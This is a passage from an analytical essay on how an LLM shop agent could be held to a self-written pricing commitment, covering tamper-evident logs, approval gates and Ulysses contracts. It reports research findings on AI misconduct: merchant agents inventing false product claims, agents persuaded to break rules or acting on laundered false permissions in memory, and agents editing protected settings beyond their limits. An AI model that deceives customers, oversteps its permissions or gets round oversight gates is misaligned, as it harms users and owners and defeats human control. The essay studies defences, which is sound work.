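An agent can forfeit points as well as money. In the board game used in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents cross a board by giving up coloured chips, and each may promise to supply chips for some of the other's squares. Under one kind of contract, a program transfers the promised chip automatically, and an agent that no longer has the chip scores zero. A spare chip is worth 5 points, and an agent that finishes by the shortest route can score 70, so using a promised chip elsewhere is almost never worthwhile. Wyse and colleagues report that contracts can improve joint results beyond what ordinary trading achieves, but part of that improvement may come from the automatic transfer, which removes the option of refusing.

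They introduced contracts partly because they regard a bare promise from such an agent as cheap talk. People can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. Punishment by other agents may not make up for the missing reputation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents could each pay into a common pot. Letting them punish one another did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, although punishment does increase cooperation among people.

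Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, gave agents a reputation that lasted through six rounds of trading. Language models acted as merchants and wrote their own product listings. False claims attracted buyers but also led to complaints, which lowered a merchant's rating and later sales. That penalty alone barely changed how often the merchants made things up.

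Adding a short note reduced the share of false claims. After any round in which a merchant's rating had fallen, the software reminded it to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. When the merchant kept the note for the remaining rounds, the share of its added claims that were false was lower than among merchants that faced no penalty and got a neutral note at the same points. The difference was 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.62 for Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that had invented the most, and 0.17 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had invented less. Because the comparison merchants also got a note, an interruption alone doesn't explain the change.

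Explaining the penalty in advance worked less well. When merchants read in every round's prompt that false claims would reduce their sales, they often mentioned this in their reasoning, but about half of their added claims were still false. These were older models in a simulated market, and the stronger models in Malenfant's game did act on costs they had only read about. Even so, warning a shop agent in its notes that a breach will damage its standing may not deter it.

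Merchants that did not retain the lesson went back to inventing claims once their ratings recovered. The deterrent therefore depended on memory, which the software controlled in this experiment. A shop agent that can edit its own notes could delete the record of its last loss.

### Delay, and a second opinion from a fresh run

The harness could also impose a one-day delay before the checkout accepts a price below cost or an edit to the pricing rule takes effect. The agent loses the sale if the customer won't wait. If he does wait, the delay helps only if the agent is no longer tempted when it ends.

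A waiting period often helps a smoker, because cravings fade. But if the customer's arguments are still in the shop agent's context tomorrow, they will be as persuasive as they were today. Waiting could even make things worse, because a compaction in the meantime might drop the rule and keep the customer's story.

The context has to change, which suggests having a fresh run confirm the decision. When a run asks to delete the rule or sell below cost, the harness would start a new run with the accounts, the rule and the proposed change, but without the conversation, and would go ahead only if the new run agreed. The harness would also have to leave out the first run's reasons, because they would repeat the customer's argument. If the customer had made a checkable claim, such as that the supplier had cut its price, the harness could pass it on for the new run to verify.

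This is a proposal, and none of the experiments above tests it. The nearest evidence comes from Okamoto and colleagues, who followed some of the assistants' answers with a neutral request to double-check. Assistants that had complied kept to the rule in 80% to 100% of cases, and those that had broken it often corrected themselves. GLM 4.7 Flash did the opposite, dropping compliant answers and keeping noncompliant ones. The whole conversation was still in context in every case, so this shows the effect of asking again, not of removing the persuasion. The result is also in some tension with the marshmallow experiment of Bogdanov and colleagues, in which agents that questioned themselves before each decision gave in slightly more often.

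A fresh run would have the same weights as the first, so it couldn't correct a weakness that appears even without a customer. GLM, for example, broke the purchasing rule in 17% of trials when nobody was pressing it and the prompt mentioned no fine. The arrangement should help most with a model that reliably keeps the rule when it sees only the accounts. A developer could check this by showing fresh runs the same proposed sale with and without the conversation that led to it, and comparing how often they approve it.

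## Records that cannot be erased

A run that sells the cube for $30 and then tidies its notes may leave no sign that the shop ever had a pricing rule. If so, later runs can't learn from the breach, and the owner can't ask about it. A developer can prevent this by keeping the notes in a write-once store, where runs can add entries but can't change or remove them.

Engineers protect such records by making them tamper-proof, so that nobody can change them, or tamper-evident, so that any change leaves signs someone else can detect. A safe protects a letter in the first way. A wax seal protects it in the second, because anyone can break the seal but the recipient will see that it is broken.

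### Three entries in a chain

Tamper-evident records usually rely on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. For a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If H is the function and + means joining two texts, the shop's log might look like this:

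| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never sell below cost. | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Refused $30 for the metal cube, which cost $40. | h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2) |
| 3 | Sold a lamp for $25, which cost $18. | h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3) |

Suppose a later run changes entry 1 to "Never sell below cost, except to regular customers". The new text doesn't match h₁. If the run corrects h₁, h₂ no longer matches, because it was computed from the old h₁, and correcting h₂ makes h₃ wrong. But the run can recompute all three hashes in well under a second, and then the log is consistent again. The only remaining sign of the change is that the last hash differs from the original h₃.

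Someone else therefore has to hold h₃. If the owner copied it down last night, the owner can recompute the chain this morning and will know that an entry has changed if the result is different. The copied hash doesn't show which entry changed or recover the old text. It also doesn't cover entries added since it was copied, so a run could sell the cube at noon and rewrite the noon entry before the owner next copies the hash. Checking the hash also can't detect an entry that was false when a run first wrote it.

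In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach consider an untrusted logger that must prove to auditors that a given event is still in the log, and that the current log agrees with what it showed in the past. With a simple hash chain, checking the first of a million entries against the latest hash means working through all the rest. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree, so that a proof needs only about 20 of them. Events logged before the logger became dishonest stay tamper-evident, even if nobody knows when that happened. This suits an agent whose runs may keep honest records until a customer persuades one of them not to.

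### Logs that strangers can check

Trees of this kind already help protect the web. A browser trusts a website because a certification authority has issued it a certificate, but an authority can issue one to an impostor by mistake. *RFC 9162*, an experimental internet standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can check for suspect certificates.

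When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate within a set time. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the same standard, failure to supply the proof is evidence that the log is not working correctly. The log can also prove that it still contains everything it contained at any earlier time. People can detect a log that shows them different contents by comparing the hash at the root of the tree, as Laurie explains in an earlier draft. Without this comparison, the shop agent could keep two logs, one with the pricing rule for the owner and one without it for later runs.

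These logs make it likely that somebody will notice a bad certificate, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one. Browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force authorities to log everything they issue. The shop's checkout could similarly refuse any sale that wasn't yet in the log, so the agent could still sell the cube for $30, but not without recording the sale.

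### Storage with a lock

A tamper-proof record depends on the storage system blocking changes. Crosby and Wallach note that "write only" hardware is secure only if it works correctly, whereas a tamper-evident log provides proof of whether a record has been altered. A developer who doesn't want to build either can pay for a locking service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that whoever locks a file chooses a retention period and one of two modes.

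In governance mode, most users can't delete the file or change the lock, but users with a special permission can. To delete a locked file, they add one option to AWS's usual command. If only the developer has that permission, the agent can't delete the file or change the lock, but the developer can still correct a mistake. But if the agent uses the developer's credentials, as agents on personal computers often do, it can delete the file too.

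In compliance mode, no user can delete the file or shorten the retention period. AWS says this includes the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. According to course notes from the training company KodeKloud, an administrator can lengthen the period, but the only way to remove the file early is to delete the entire AWS account.

Either lock protects one version of a file, not its name. A run can still save a new version of the rules under the same name. It can also send a plain delete command, which hides the file behind a marker without removing any data. A harness that loads the rules by name will then get the new text or find nothing, even though the original is intact. To load the original, the harness has to request the locked version by its identifier.

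### Permanent text and present authority

Even if the harness loads the right version, a run can append "entry one is withdrawn" and then sell the cube. The store preserves the rule's text but cannot keep the rule in force. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, says that a revoked item may stay in the archive for audits but should have no authority over what the agent does now. Copies, summaries and other rules derived from the item need separate checks, since they may still influence the agent after it is removed.

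The rule can also lose its authority without being withdrawn. *RAMPART* (2026) describes a memory system that assembles an agent's context from separate blocks before each call to the model and can leave any of them out. The agent gets no notice and can't distinguish a missing block from something it never knew. RAMPART leaves blocks out deliberately, for example to take away a tool, but the same loss could happen by accident with a log that only grows. If the harness loaded only the latest entries, it would drop entry one first.

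If the rule does reach the context, the agent may read it and sell anyway, as many agents did in *Unfinished-Bench*.

Cryptographic commitments are also very hard to go back on, but they fix a hidden value, not a future act. Suppose the agent wants to settle its lowest price for the cube before the haggling starts, without revealing it. It joins "$40" to a long random number and gives the customer the hash of the two. (Without the random number, the customer could hash every price from $1 to $100 and look for a match.) Afterwards the agent reveals both, and the customer checks them against the hash. The agent can't claim that its lowest price was $50, because it would need another random number that produced the same hash. But nothing in this procedure stops it from selling at $30, although the customer would then learn that he had paid less than the agent's own limit.

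### Withdrawals that go missing

When a withdrawal is proper, for example because the shop's owner has released the agent from the rule, it has to reach the runs that act on the log. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems, some of which mark an outdated record as revoked but keep it. They stored an old policy that permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, together with the policy that replaced it, and then had an agent make a decision on the subject.

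Two of the systems, Graphiti and a version of mem0 with its usual filter switched off, returned both policies and reported that the old one was revoked. But the application gave the agent only the text of each policy, as is usual, so the agent never saw the revocation. Across nine models, agents took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. They had two contradictory policies and nothing to show which was in force, so they were not disobeying. Telling them to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. When the store withheld the records it had marked as revoked, no agent took the harmful action.

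The old policy came first in the results every time. These systems rank records by how similar they are to the question, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies scored well because their wording was more absolute. The shop's log could have a related weakness, since a search prompted by an offer for the cube would probably find "never sell below cost" and miss "entry one is withdrawn", which doesn't mention prices. Later runs would then keep refusing sales that the owner had allowed. A withdrawal that repeats the rule it cancels would be easier to find.

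The withdrawal may also never get into memory. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), one model read an organisation's history in instalments and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. A second model, which saw only that memory, then handled requests. Across the seven models that wrote memories, up to 45.4% of forbidden requests were made to look permitted. When a memory contained such a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. With a corrected memory, it did so in one of 390 trials.

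Lost revocations explain only some of these errors. In purchasing and in finance, which had the highest rate, the writers mostly mistook casual restatements of a permission for a change in it. In cybersecurity, the main cause was that the software rejected entries recording legitimate changes, often because the entries were too long. The old permissions therefore stayed active, and agents carried out 10.5% of the forbidden requests. Cerruti and colleagues then instructed the writers to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted. This helped greatly in the other two fields, but in cybersecurity the rate rose to 20.4%, as the writers produced more rejected entries.

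They also tried a permanent log. The writer only had to identify what had changed in each instalment, and ordinary code added those changes to the log and worked out the current permissions. Forbidden actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but the share of permitted requests that agents carried out also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%. The log was still missing any grants and revocations that the writer had overlooked.

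The organisations and their histories were synthetic, but the same failure could easily defeat a self-written commitment. Adopting a commitment often means ending an earlier permission. Suppose the shop's notes say that staff get 25% off, and the agent decides to stop giving discounts. If that update fails to save, the next run will find the old permission and no sign that anyone ended it.

A more successful remedy was to discard the memory and rebuild it from the full history after every three instalments. Forbidden actions fell from an average of 27.7% to 4.3%, and agents carried out slightly more of the permitted requests. Rebuilding requires the full history, so this result is a practical reason to keep one that no run can erase. But the improvement can fade quickly. In a small purchasing test, the rate of forbidden actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading restatements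 and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

### "No run may change this note"

The run that writes the rule might try to prevent withdrawal by adding "no run may change or withdraw this note". A later run can't delete that sentence from a write-once store, but it can append "entry one is withdrawn, including the part about withdrawal", leaving two conflicting entries in the log.

Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, calls a legal rule self-entrenched when it prohibits its own amendment. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) discusses a way around entrenchment, the theory of double amendment, under which Brazil's legislators could change the protected parts of their constitution by first amending the clause that protects them. A drafter can try to block this by making the clause protect itself too, as the agent's note does.

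The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that even an ordinary amending clause can't be the authority for its own replacement. Suppose a constitution accepts an amendment if and only if two-thirds of the legislature vote for it, and the legislature uses this clause to substitute one that requires three-quarters. Ross's reasoning, as Suber reports it, would go as follows:

1. The new clause is valid only because the legislature followed the old one.
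2. The old clause makes a two-thirds vote enough for any amendment, and the new one makes it too few.
3. The old clause would therefore be a premise in an argument whose conclusion contradicts it.
4. No argument from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts one of them is valid.

Since countries do replace their amending clauses, Ross inferred that an unwritten rule that nobody can change stands above each constitution. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the clause sets up until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor.

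Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, replies that the only reason to believe in Ross's higher rule is that it would remove the contradiction. He grants that the contradiction exists but denies that it makes the change unlawful. By his count, 47 of the 50 American states have amended their amending clauses. In his view, such changes are law because the people and officials of the system accept them. Self-entrenchment fails for the same reason, since a later generation can decide that no earlier one had the power to bind it. Two people who sign a contract with a clause against revoking it can likewise agree to revoke it, because the contract's authority came from their agreement.

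Ross and Suber disagree about what gives an amending clause its authority, but both look for it outside the clause. The agent's log also needs an outside rule to determine whether "entry one is withdrawn" has any effect. That rule could let later entries override earlier ones, or it could make entry one stand regardless of what follows. Writing the rule in the log doesn't help, because a later run can append a different one. The developer could put it in the harness's code, where it would serve as Ross's higher rule, except that somebody actually wrote it and can change it. Otherwise the note depends on acceptance, as Suber's constitutions do, which means each run has to keep treating entry one as final even when a customer gives it reasons not to.

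### Sales that stay on the record

A permanent log at least prevents a run from hiding what it did. If the log shows that a run withdrew the pricing rule at 2:05 and sold the cube at 2:06, the owner can guess that it withdrew the rule to make the sale. If the run withdrew the rule at the weekly review and the log shows a new supplier price beside the withdrawal, the change looks more like a response to the new price.

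Later runs can also see the sale, which gives the present run a reason to refuse. With the earlier figures from Bénabou and Tirole's model, refusing made sense only if a later run had more than a 0.75 chance of learning of the sale. If the checkout writes the sales entries and the harness always loads them, that chance could be close to 1, though the log would preserve the agent's mistakes just as reliably.

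However, later runs may draw the wrong lesson from what they see. In another experiment, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history after each request, stating what the agent had decided, and let the writer update its memory from that history. The writers created 171 permissions based only on these lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no substance. Forbidden actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the share of permitted requests that agents carried out ended 14.3 points lower than in the comparison group. A shop run could similarly misread a recorded $30 sale as a permission. The checkout could label the sale as a breach of entry one, which would be harder to misread, but the experiment did not include such labels.

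## Giving another party control over edits and release

A permanent log can show the shop's owner that a run broke the pricing rule, but only after the customer has left with the cube. Ulysses needed a restraint that worked while he was listening to the Sirens. The rope was enough because the men who could untie it refused to. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* retells the story with Ulysses and his men agreeing beforehand that they must not untie him until the ship was safely past the Sirens' reach. The wax in their ears kept out the song and his begging, but they could still see the coast, so they knew when to release him.

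If every run can edit the notes, the shop agent has no equivalent of the crew that kept Ulysses tied to the mast. Its developer could provide one by having the harness hold each proposed change to the pricing rule until another party approves it. A run haggling with a customer could still ask to delete "never sell below cost", but asking alone wouldn't change the rule. The other party would also have to control the checkout, because a run could otherwise sell the cube for $30, below cost, without editing the note.

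### What a Ulysses contract has to settle

Since the 1970s, advocates of self-binding directives, also known as Ulysses contracts, have proposed a similar arrangement for people whose severe mental illness comes and goes. While she is well, a person with bipolar disorder instructs clinicians to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, she cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances it covers, and a member of the treatment team signs it with her.

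When she does refuse, somebody has to decide whether this is the kind of refusal she meant them to overrule. In Washington State, the Revised Code's *RCW 71.32.060 Execution of directive* (2018) requires the author to state whether she wants to be able to revoke the directive while she is incapacitated, and at least two adults must witness the document. Under *RCW 71.32.080 Revocation*, an author who has capacity (roughly, the ability to make such decisions) may revoke all or part of the directive in writing. An author without capacity may revoke it only if she kept that power when she signed. The form in Thomson Reuters' *Washington mental health advance directive* (2015) lists who can find that she lacks capacity: a court, two health care providers, or one mental health professional together with one provider, so a single doctor who disagrees with her cannot set her revocation aside.

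The evidence for such a finding is harder to specify. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes that the directive itself should inform the assessment of capacity. A patient could, for example, describe how she talks and spends money when she is becoming manic. Clinicians could then enforce the directive only if the assessment found that she had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. But according to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, people usually intend Ulysses contracts to apply whenever named conditions occur, such as a drug user's craving, even though the patient will probably still be legally competent. Enforcing a contract against a competent patient is harder to justify, because a medical directive generally does not bind a competent person who has changed her mind (*Consent in flux*).

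Nobody has a test of decision-making capacity for a run of a language model. The run that is haggling over the cube isn't ill, and it is the same model as the run that wrote the rule. A Ulysses contract for the shop agent would therefore have to specify conditions that an outsider can check, as the crew could check the coast. For example, it could forbid any run to change the pricing rule while a customer's messages are in its context. The harness assembles the context, so it could enforce this without judging the run's reasons. A run at the weekly review, with only the accounts in its context, could still revoke the rule.

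The customer could still influence the weekly review. If he persuaded the agent during a run, it could leave the note "regular customers are unhappy with the cost rule, reconsider", and the review would then include his argument in the agent's own words. The harness would have to keep such notes out of the review or mark where they came from.

The other party also needs to know that the agent means to end the rule. *New VSED Advance Directive*, which concerns people with advanced dementia, argues that nobody can revoke a directive without understanding what she is revoking. A run that deletes the pricing rule while clearing out old files also doesn't understand what it is revoking, although, unlike a patient with advanced dementia, it could if it read the rule. The harness could return the deleted line and ask the run whether it means to cancel that commitment.

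### What patients think of being overruled

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the views of people who might write these directives. They had surveyed the mailing list of a British charity for people with bipolar disorder, and 565 respondents with the diagnosis gave usable explanations of their answers. Of these, 82% endorsed self-binding, 7% were ambivalent and 12% rejected it. Among those in favour, 89% said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Of all 565 respondents, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health, and about a third had been there involuntarily.

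We can't infer from the survey how common these opinions are among patients in general, because only 5.6% of the people on the list completed it, and those with strong feelings about the subject were probably more likely to do so. The reasons respondents gave are more informative than the percentages. Of the 65 people who rejected self-binding, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was valid, and about half worried about how a directive would be drafted or applied.

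The same disagreement could arise over the shop. The run that did the accounts may think the haggling run was led astray, but the haggling run may have learned something true about the cube. A recovered patient remembers both states and can say which state's wishes she wants followed. No run of the agent remembers both conversations, though a later run can read the records of both. Someone else therefore has to do more of the judging.

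Giving another party the power to enforce a commitment does not guarantee that they will use it well. The Netherlands has had legally enforceable self-binding directives since 2008. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Several patients valued the earlier treatment their directives allowed. One psychiatrist described a patient who had written his own criteria for compulsory treatment, so that staff could step in before he became dangerous enough for the ordinary law to apply. But interviewees found it hard to decide when to put a directive into effect, and patients were disappointed when professionals did not follow theirs. The legal procedure is slow, and few people have completed a directive.

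The policy expert said that having a directive was enough for some patients to continue treatment voluntarily. An agent might likewise keep its rule without asking for an exception if it knew the owner would refuse. But these interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show whether patients continued because the directive could be enforced or because it served as a reminder.

### Entitlement and file permissions

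For a psychiatric directive, the same law determines who may end the commitment and who can stop the author from ignoring it. For a software agent, these can be determined separately, because the power to release someone from a commitment is an entitlement, while the power to write to a memory file depends on how a developer has set up the software.

When an agent makes a commitment to someone, that person is the one who can end it. Suppose a customer asks the shop to keep the cube for him until Friday, and the agent promises to do so and writes "cube reserved until Friday" in its notes. If he says on Wednesday that he no longer wants it, the agent can then sell the cube to someone else, even though he has no access to the file and the line is still there. Had he said nothing, the agent would still owe him the cube, even if it deleted the line on Thursday.

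The pricing rule is less clear, because the agent may have made it only to itself, which again raises the puzzle of how a promise can bind someone who can release themselves from it. The agent could avoid the puzzle by promising the owner that it will never sell below cost. Then the owner, but not a customer, could release the agent from the promise, whatever the file permissions were. This only helps if the agent can tell, in later runs, whether a message comes from the owner or a customer.

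### Whose word an agent accepts

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models can tell who is entitled to release them. They call this entitlement standing. For a commitment c, owed to a person y, the people with standing are

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : the operator's policy lets z release c}

The person who received a promise can release the agent from it, as can anyone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy. Seniority alone does not give anyone this right, and the same colleague may be able to cancel one promise but not another.

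In a typical episode, Alice asks the office assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later someone cancels the request. It may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. Then the agenda becomes final, and the assistant must decide whether to book the room. Wei and colleagues combined 15 situations like this with eight kinds of promise, three wordings and a short or long wait. Half of the resulting 1,440 episodes included a policy that only the requester, or someone the requester had named, could cancel. They set aside a quarter of the episodes for tuning and reported results from the rest.

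An agent can go wrong by dropping a promise when someone without the authority to cancel it says to, or by keeping one after a valid release. The six models had different weaknesses. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, carried out its promise in 69% of runs after the requester had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then went ahead when the condition was met a few messages later. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, never carried out a promise the requester had directly cancelled. But without the policy, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a colleague directly cancelled it, and in 97% and 100% after the manager did.

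The models dropped some promises for reasons unrelated to the cancellation. Qwen3.8-27B failed to carry out 31% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, and Sol failed to carry out 17%. All of Sol's failures on these promises came from one badly designed task, which asked it to post an announcement without supplying the text. The difference between 17% and 83% is still large, and the policy greatly reduced the error. Under the policy, both models usually checked with the requester before dropping a promise.

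Without the policy, models also tended to go ahead when the requester cancelled and a colleague then told them to proceed after all. Five of the six models did so in 67% to 100% of these runs, while Sol did so in 8%. The shop's owner therefore can't withdraw permission for a sale and assume that the agent will ignore a shop assistant who gives it back.

A customer might instead claim to be passing on the owner's decision. Wei and colleagues tested second-hand reports like this, where the right response is to ask the person concerned. Without the policy, Sol asked that person after 89% of reports from a colleague but never after a report from the manager, so it deferred most where a mistaken or dishonest report could do the most damage. Staff in Anthropic's office exploited a similar weakness when they convinced its shopkeeper that one of them was now chief executive.

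### A ledger of promises

Because some agents had lost track of cancellations, Wei and colleagues first had the software show each agent its open promise and the person it was owed to. The agents became less willing to drop promises on a bystander's word, but three of them became more likely to carry out promises that the requester had cancelled. Gemma 4 12B did so in 74% of runs, up from 53%, because it followed a record that still described the promise as open. Adding a line with the promise's current status lowered Gemma's rate to 32%.

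In that test, the software already had a record of which cancellations were valid. In another test, five of the models kept their own ledger. They could add a promise, name the person it was owed to, and later mark it as released, done or on hold. The software showed them the ledger after every message. Qwen3.5-9B now carried out released promises in 6% of runs instead of 67%, and Gemma in 4% instead of 53%. Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 32% to 24%, because it often recorded the release and then acted anyway.

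But the agents had not been told whose cancellations counted. Depending on the model, they recorded a cancellation by someone with no authority to cancel as a release in 42% to 85% of runs. All five models then dropped promises after such cancellations more often than they had without a ledger. Adding the policy reduced these false entries to 0% for GPT-6 Luna and 1% for Qwen3.8-27B, but the rate was still 46% for Qwen3.5-9B and 68% for Llama. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both the ledger and the policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

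The experiment used scripted chats about office errands in which the agents had promised to do what somebody asked, and nobody tempted them to break a rule of their own. It still suggests how to design a ledger for the shop. Beside "never sell below cost", the ledger should show that the commitment is to the owner, whether it is still in force, and who last changed its status. The harness could also refuse to mark the rule as released unless the instruction came from the owner's account. Then, even if a customer convinced the agent that the owner had agreed, the ledger would not change.

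### Changes that the agent can only propose

A harness that refuses some entries has taken over part of the power to write. The agent can go on suggesting changes, while something else decides which of them last. The self-rewriting coding agent in *Ouroboros* works this way. Each change has to pass a review before later tasks run on it:

1. The agent prepares the exact change, and the software computes a fingerprint of it.
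2. A panel of several models examines the change, with the agent's numbered principles in front of them. If the panel falls short of a quorum, the change cannot pass.
3. The software computes the fingerprint again and stops the process if the change is no longer the one that the panel saw.

Without the third step, the shop agent could get approval to correct a spelling mistake and then save a version of the file that left out the pricing rule.

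One Ouroboros agent, called Hope, has been in public use since February 2026. People suggest improvements to it, and it decides which to attempt. By early August, 1,522 of its attempts to edit itself had gone to a review panel, which had recently been blocking 63.5% of such attempts. The panel was clearly limiting the agent's edits, but the block rate doesn't measure how many of the blocked changes were bad or how many bad ones were approved. The operator's stop command and the spending limit are outside the agent, so they don't depend on the panel's judgement.

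Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, used tests instead of a panel. After a failure, the agent writes a new rule for itself. Software that the agent cannot edit then replays up to three earlier sessions with a similar failure, and up to two in which something had gone well, with the new rule in place. It scores each session on several measures from 0 to 1, and keeps the rule only if

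- the measure that the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in one or more of the failed sessions, and
- no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

Four models each worked through four sets of tasks. They proposed 2,306 rules in all, and the software kept 1,244. It rejected 383 rules because of replay results. Of those, 211 had fixed the original failure but made something else worse. An agent that kept every rule that fixed its immediate problem would have kept all 211.

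The shop agent could easily write such a rule. After losing the $30 customer, it proposes "accept any reasonable offer for old stock". The cube sells when that conversation is replayed, so the rule seems to work. But last week another customer haggled over a lamp and then paid full price, and when that conversation is replayed under the new rule, he gets the lamp for less. The software would reject the rule because of the lamp sale, but only if that conversation happened to be one of the two it replayed.

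A gate of this kind can block a harmful edit only if its tests measure the harm. If the shop's harness scored runs by customer satisfaction, a proposal to delete "never sell below cost" would probably pass, since the rule makes the agent refuse sales that would please customers. The developer would have to score profit and include past cases in which refusing a sale turned out well. Even then, the tests could show only whether the shop does better without the rule, not whether the agent is entitled to drop a promise to the owner.

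Some ways of testing a rule change would also put a commitment at risk. When the software could not replay old sessions, it put the new rule into force and watched the next three sessions. In one set of command-line tasks, where replays were never possible, it rejected none of the agents' rules. If the shop tested deleting its pricing rule this way, the cube could be gone before the trial ended.

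Tayebati and colleagues also found that rules that had each passed their own test could work poorly together. With one model, the advantage over an agent without the system shrank steadily and became a small disadvantage as the number of active rules grew from about 13 to 70. Across all 16 comparisons, agents with the system scored higher than agents without it, but the difference was clearly more than chance in only two. They did not test agents that kept their rules without any check, so they did not measure the benefit of the gate itself. They also assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate.

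### A refusal at the point of writing

If the developer already knows which settings the agent should never change, the software can refuse to save changes to them, and neither a panel nor a set of replays is necessary. Hossain and Mahmud (2026) measured the effect of this check in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*. Without it, a frontier model saved a change to a protected setting in 25 of 72 requests. With it, two models attempted such a change in 65 of 167 requests, and the software saved none of them.

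Users prompted these edits by asking for something and telling the agent that it could change its settings. The agents hadn't written the limits, so the results don't indicate how often an agent would try to undo its own commitment. They do show that software can enforce a limit that a model would otherwise have changed while trying to be helpful.

Refusing every edit, whatever the reason, would stop a charming customer from getting the pricing rule changed, but it would also prevent a run from fixing a mistake it had found in the rule. Someone outside the agent therefore still needs to be able to change the rule.

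### Who should hold the power

The person talking to the agent could control edits and release. In the shop, the customer should be able to release the agent from a promise made to him, but should not be in charge of the pricing rule. A personal assistant's user may also be its owner, which makes the user a more natural choice. The difficulty is recognising the owner. The software that Hossain and Mahmud studied could not tell whether a message came from the owner or a stranger, so it refused changes to protected settings even when the owner asked in conversation. The owner had to make those changes directly, outside the chat. Ouroboros similarly has a separate, authenticated channel for its operator.

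The operator (the business that runs the agent) is the obvious holder for a rule about its own money. The shop's owner is entitled to end the rule, knows the business, and doesn't have to read the customer's messages. But the owner may be asleep when the agent asks, and someone who receives twenty requests a day may start approving them without much thought. If the harness blocks the sale until the owner answers, the shop loses some business when the owner is slow, and emergencies would need a different default.

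The operator is a worse choice when the commitment protects someone else. Suppose the agent has promised customers never to pass on their addresses, and someone offers the operator money for the list. The operator can change the file, but can't release the agent from its promise to the customers. The harness could instead block any disclosure of a customer's address unless that customer consents. For customers to be able to count on the promise, the developer would also have to prevent the operator from removing that requirement.

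A second model is always available and costs far less than a person, but it can also be lenient. The manager agent in Anthropic's office approved most of the shopkeeper's requests for generosity. Two models may also make the same mistakes. Wei and colleagues asked several models to label 200 messages that one of the researchers had already labelled. One question was whether a message told the requester that the agent was dropping a promise, and why. GPT-6 Astra agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on nearly every label, including those on which Sol and the researcher differed, so using Astra to check Sol would have caught few of these errors. Both models come from OpenAI, and a model from another developer might have caught more, but *Ouroboros* acknowledges that even its mixed panel can share the agent's blind spots.

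The problem should be worst when the second opinion comes from another run of the same model. Suppose one customer story in ten fools every run of the model that hears it, and each of the others fools a run one time in ten. A single run then approves a bad sale with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

If two runs must both approve, and both hear the story, the probability is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109

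If the two runs' mistakes were independent, the chance of both being wrong would have been 0.19², or about 0.036. Adding a third run would lower the actual chance of all of them being wrong only to about 0.101, and no number of further runs could lower it below 0.1. A fresh run that never hears the story might help more than a third run that does.

For the pricing rule, the owner could keep the power to release the agent from it, and simple code could refuse any edit or below-cost sale that the owner hasn't approved. A model could still help by turning away weak requests before they reached the owner. If it was too lenient, the owner would have more messages to read, and if it was too strict, the shop would miss a few sales that the owner would have allowed. Either way, the agent could not sell the cube for $30 without the owner's consent.

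## Whether other parties can rely on a commitment its author can delete

The owner knows the shop agent can't sell the cube for $30 without permission, because the owner chose how the harness works, but a customer knows only what he can see and what the agent tells him. If he thinks enough arguing will get him the lower price, he will argue, and the shop may lose the sale even though its rule holds. The rule can influence him, as Schelling's negotiator influences the other side, only if he knows about it and expects it to be in force when he makes his last offer.

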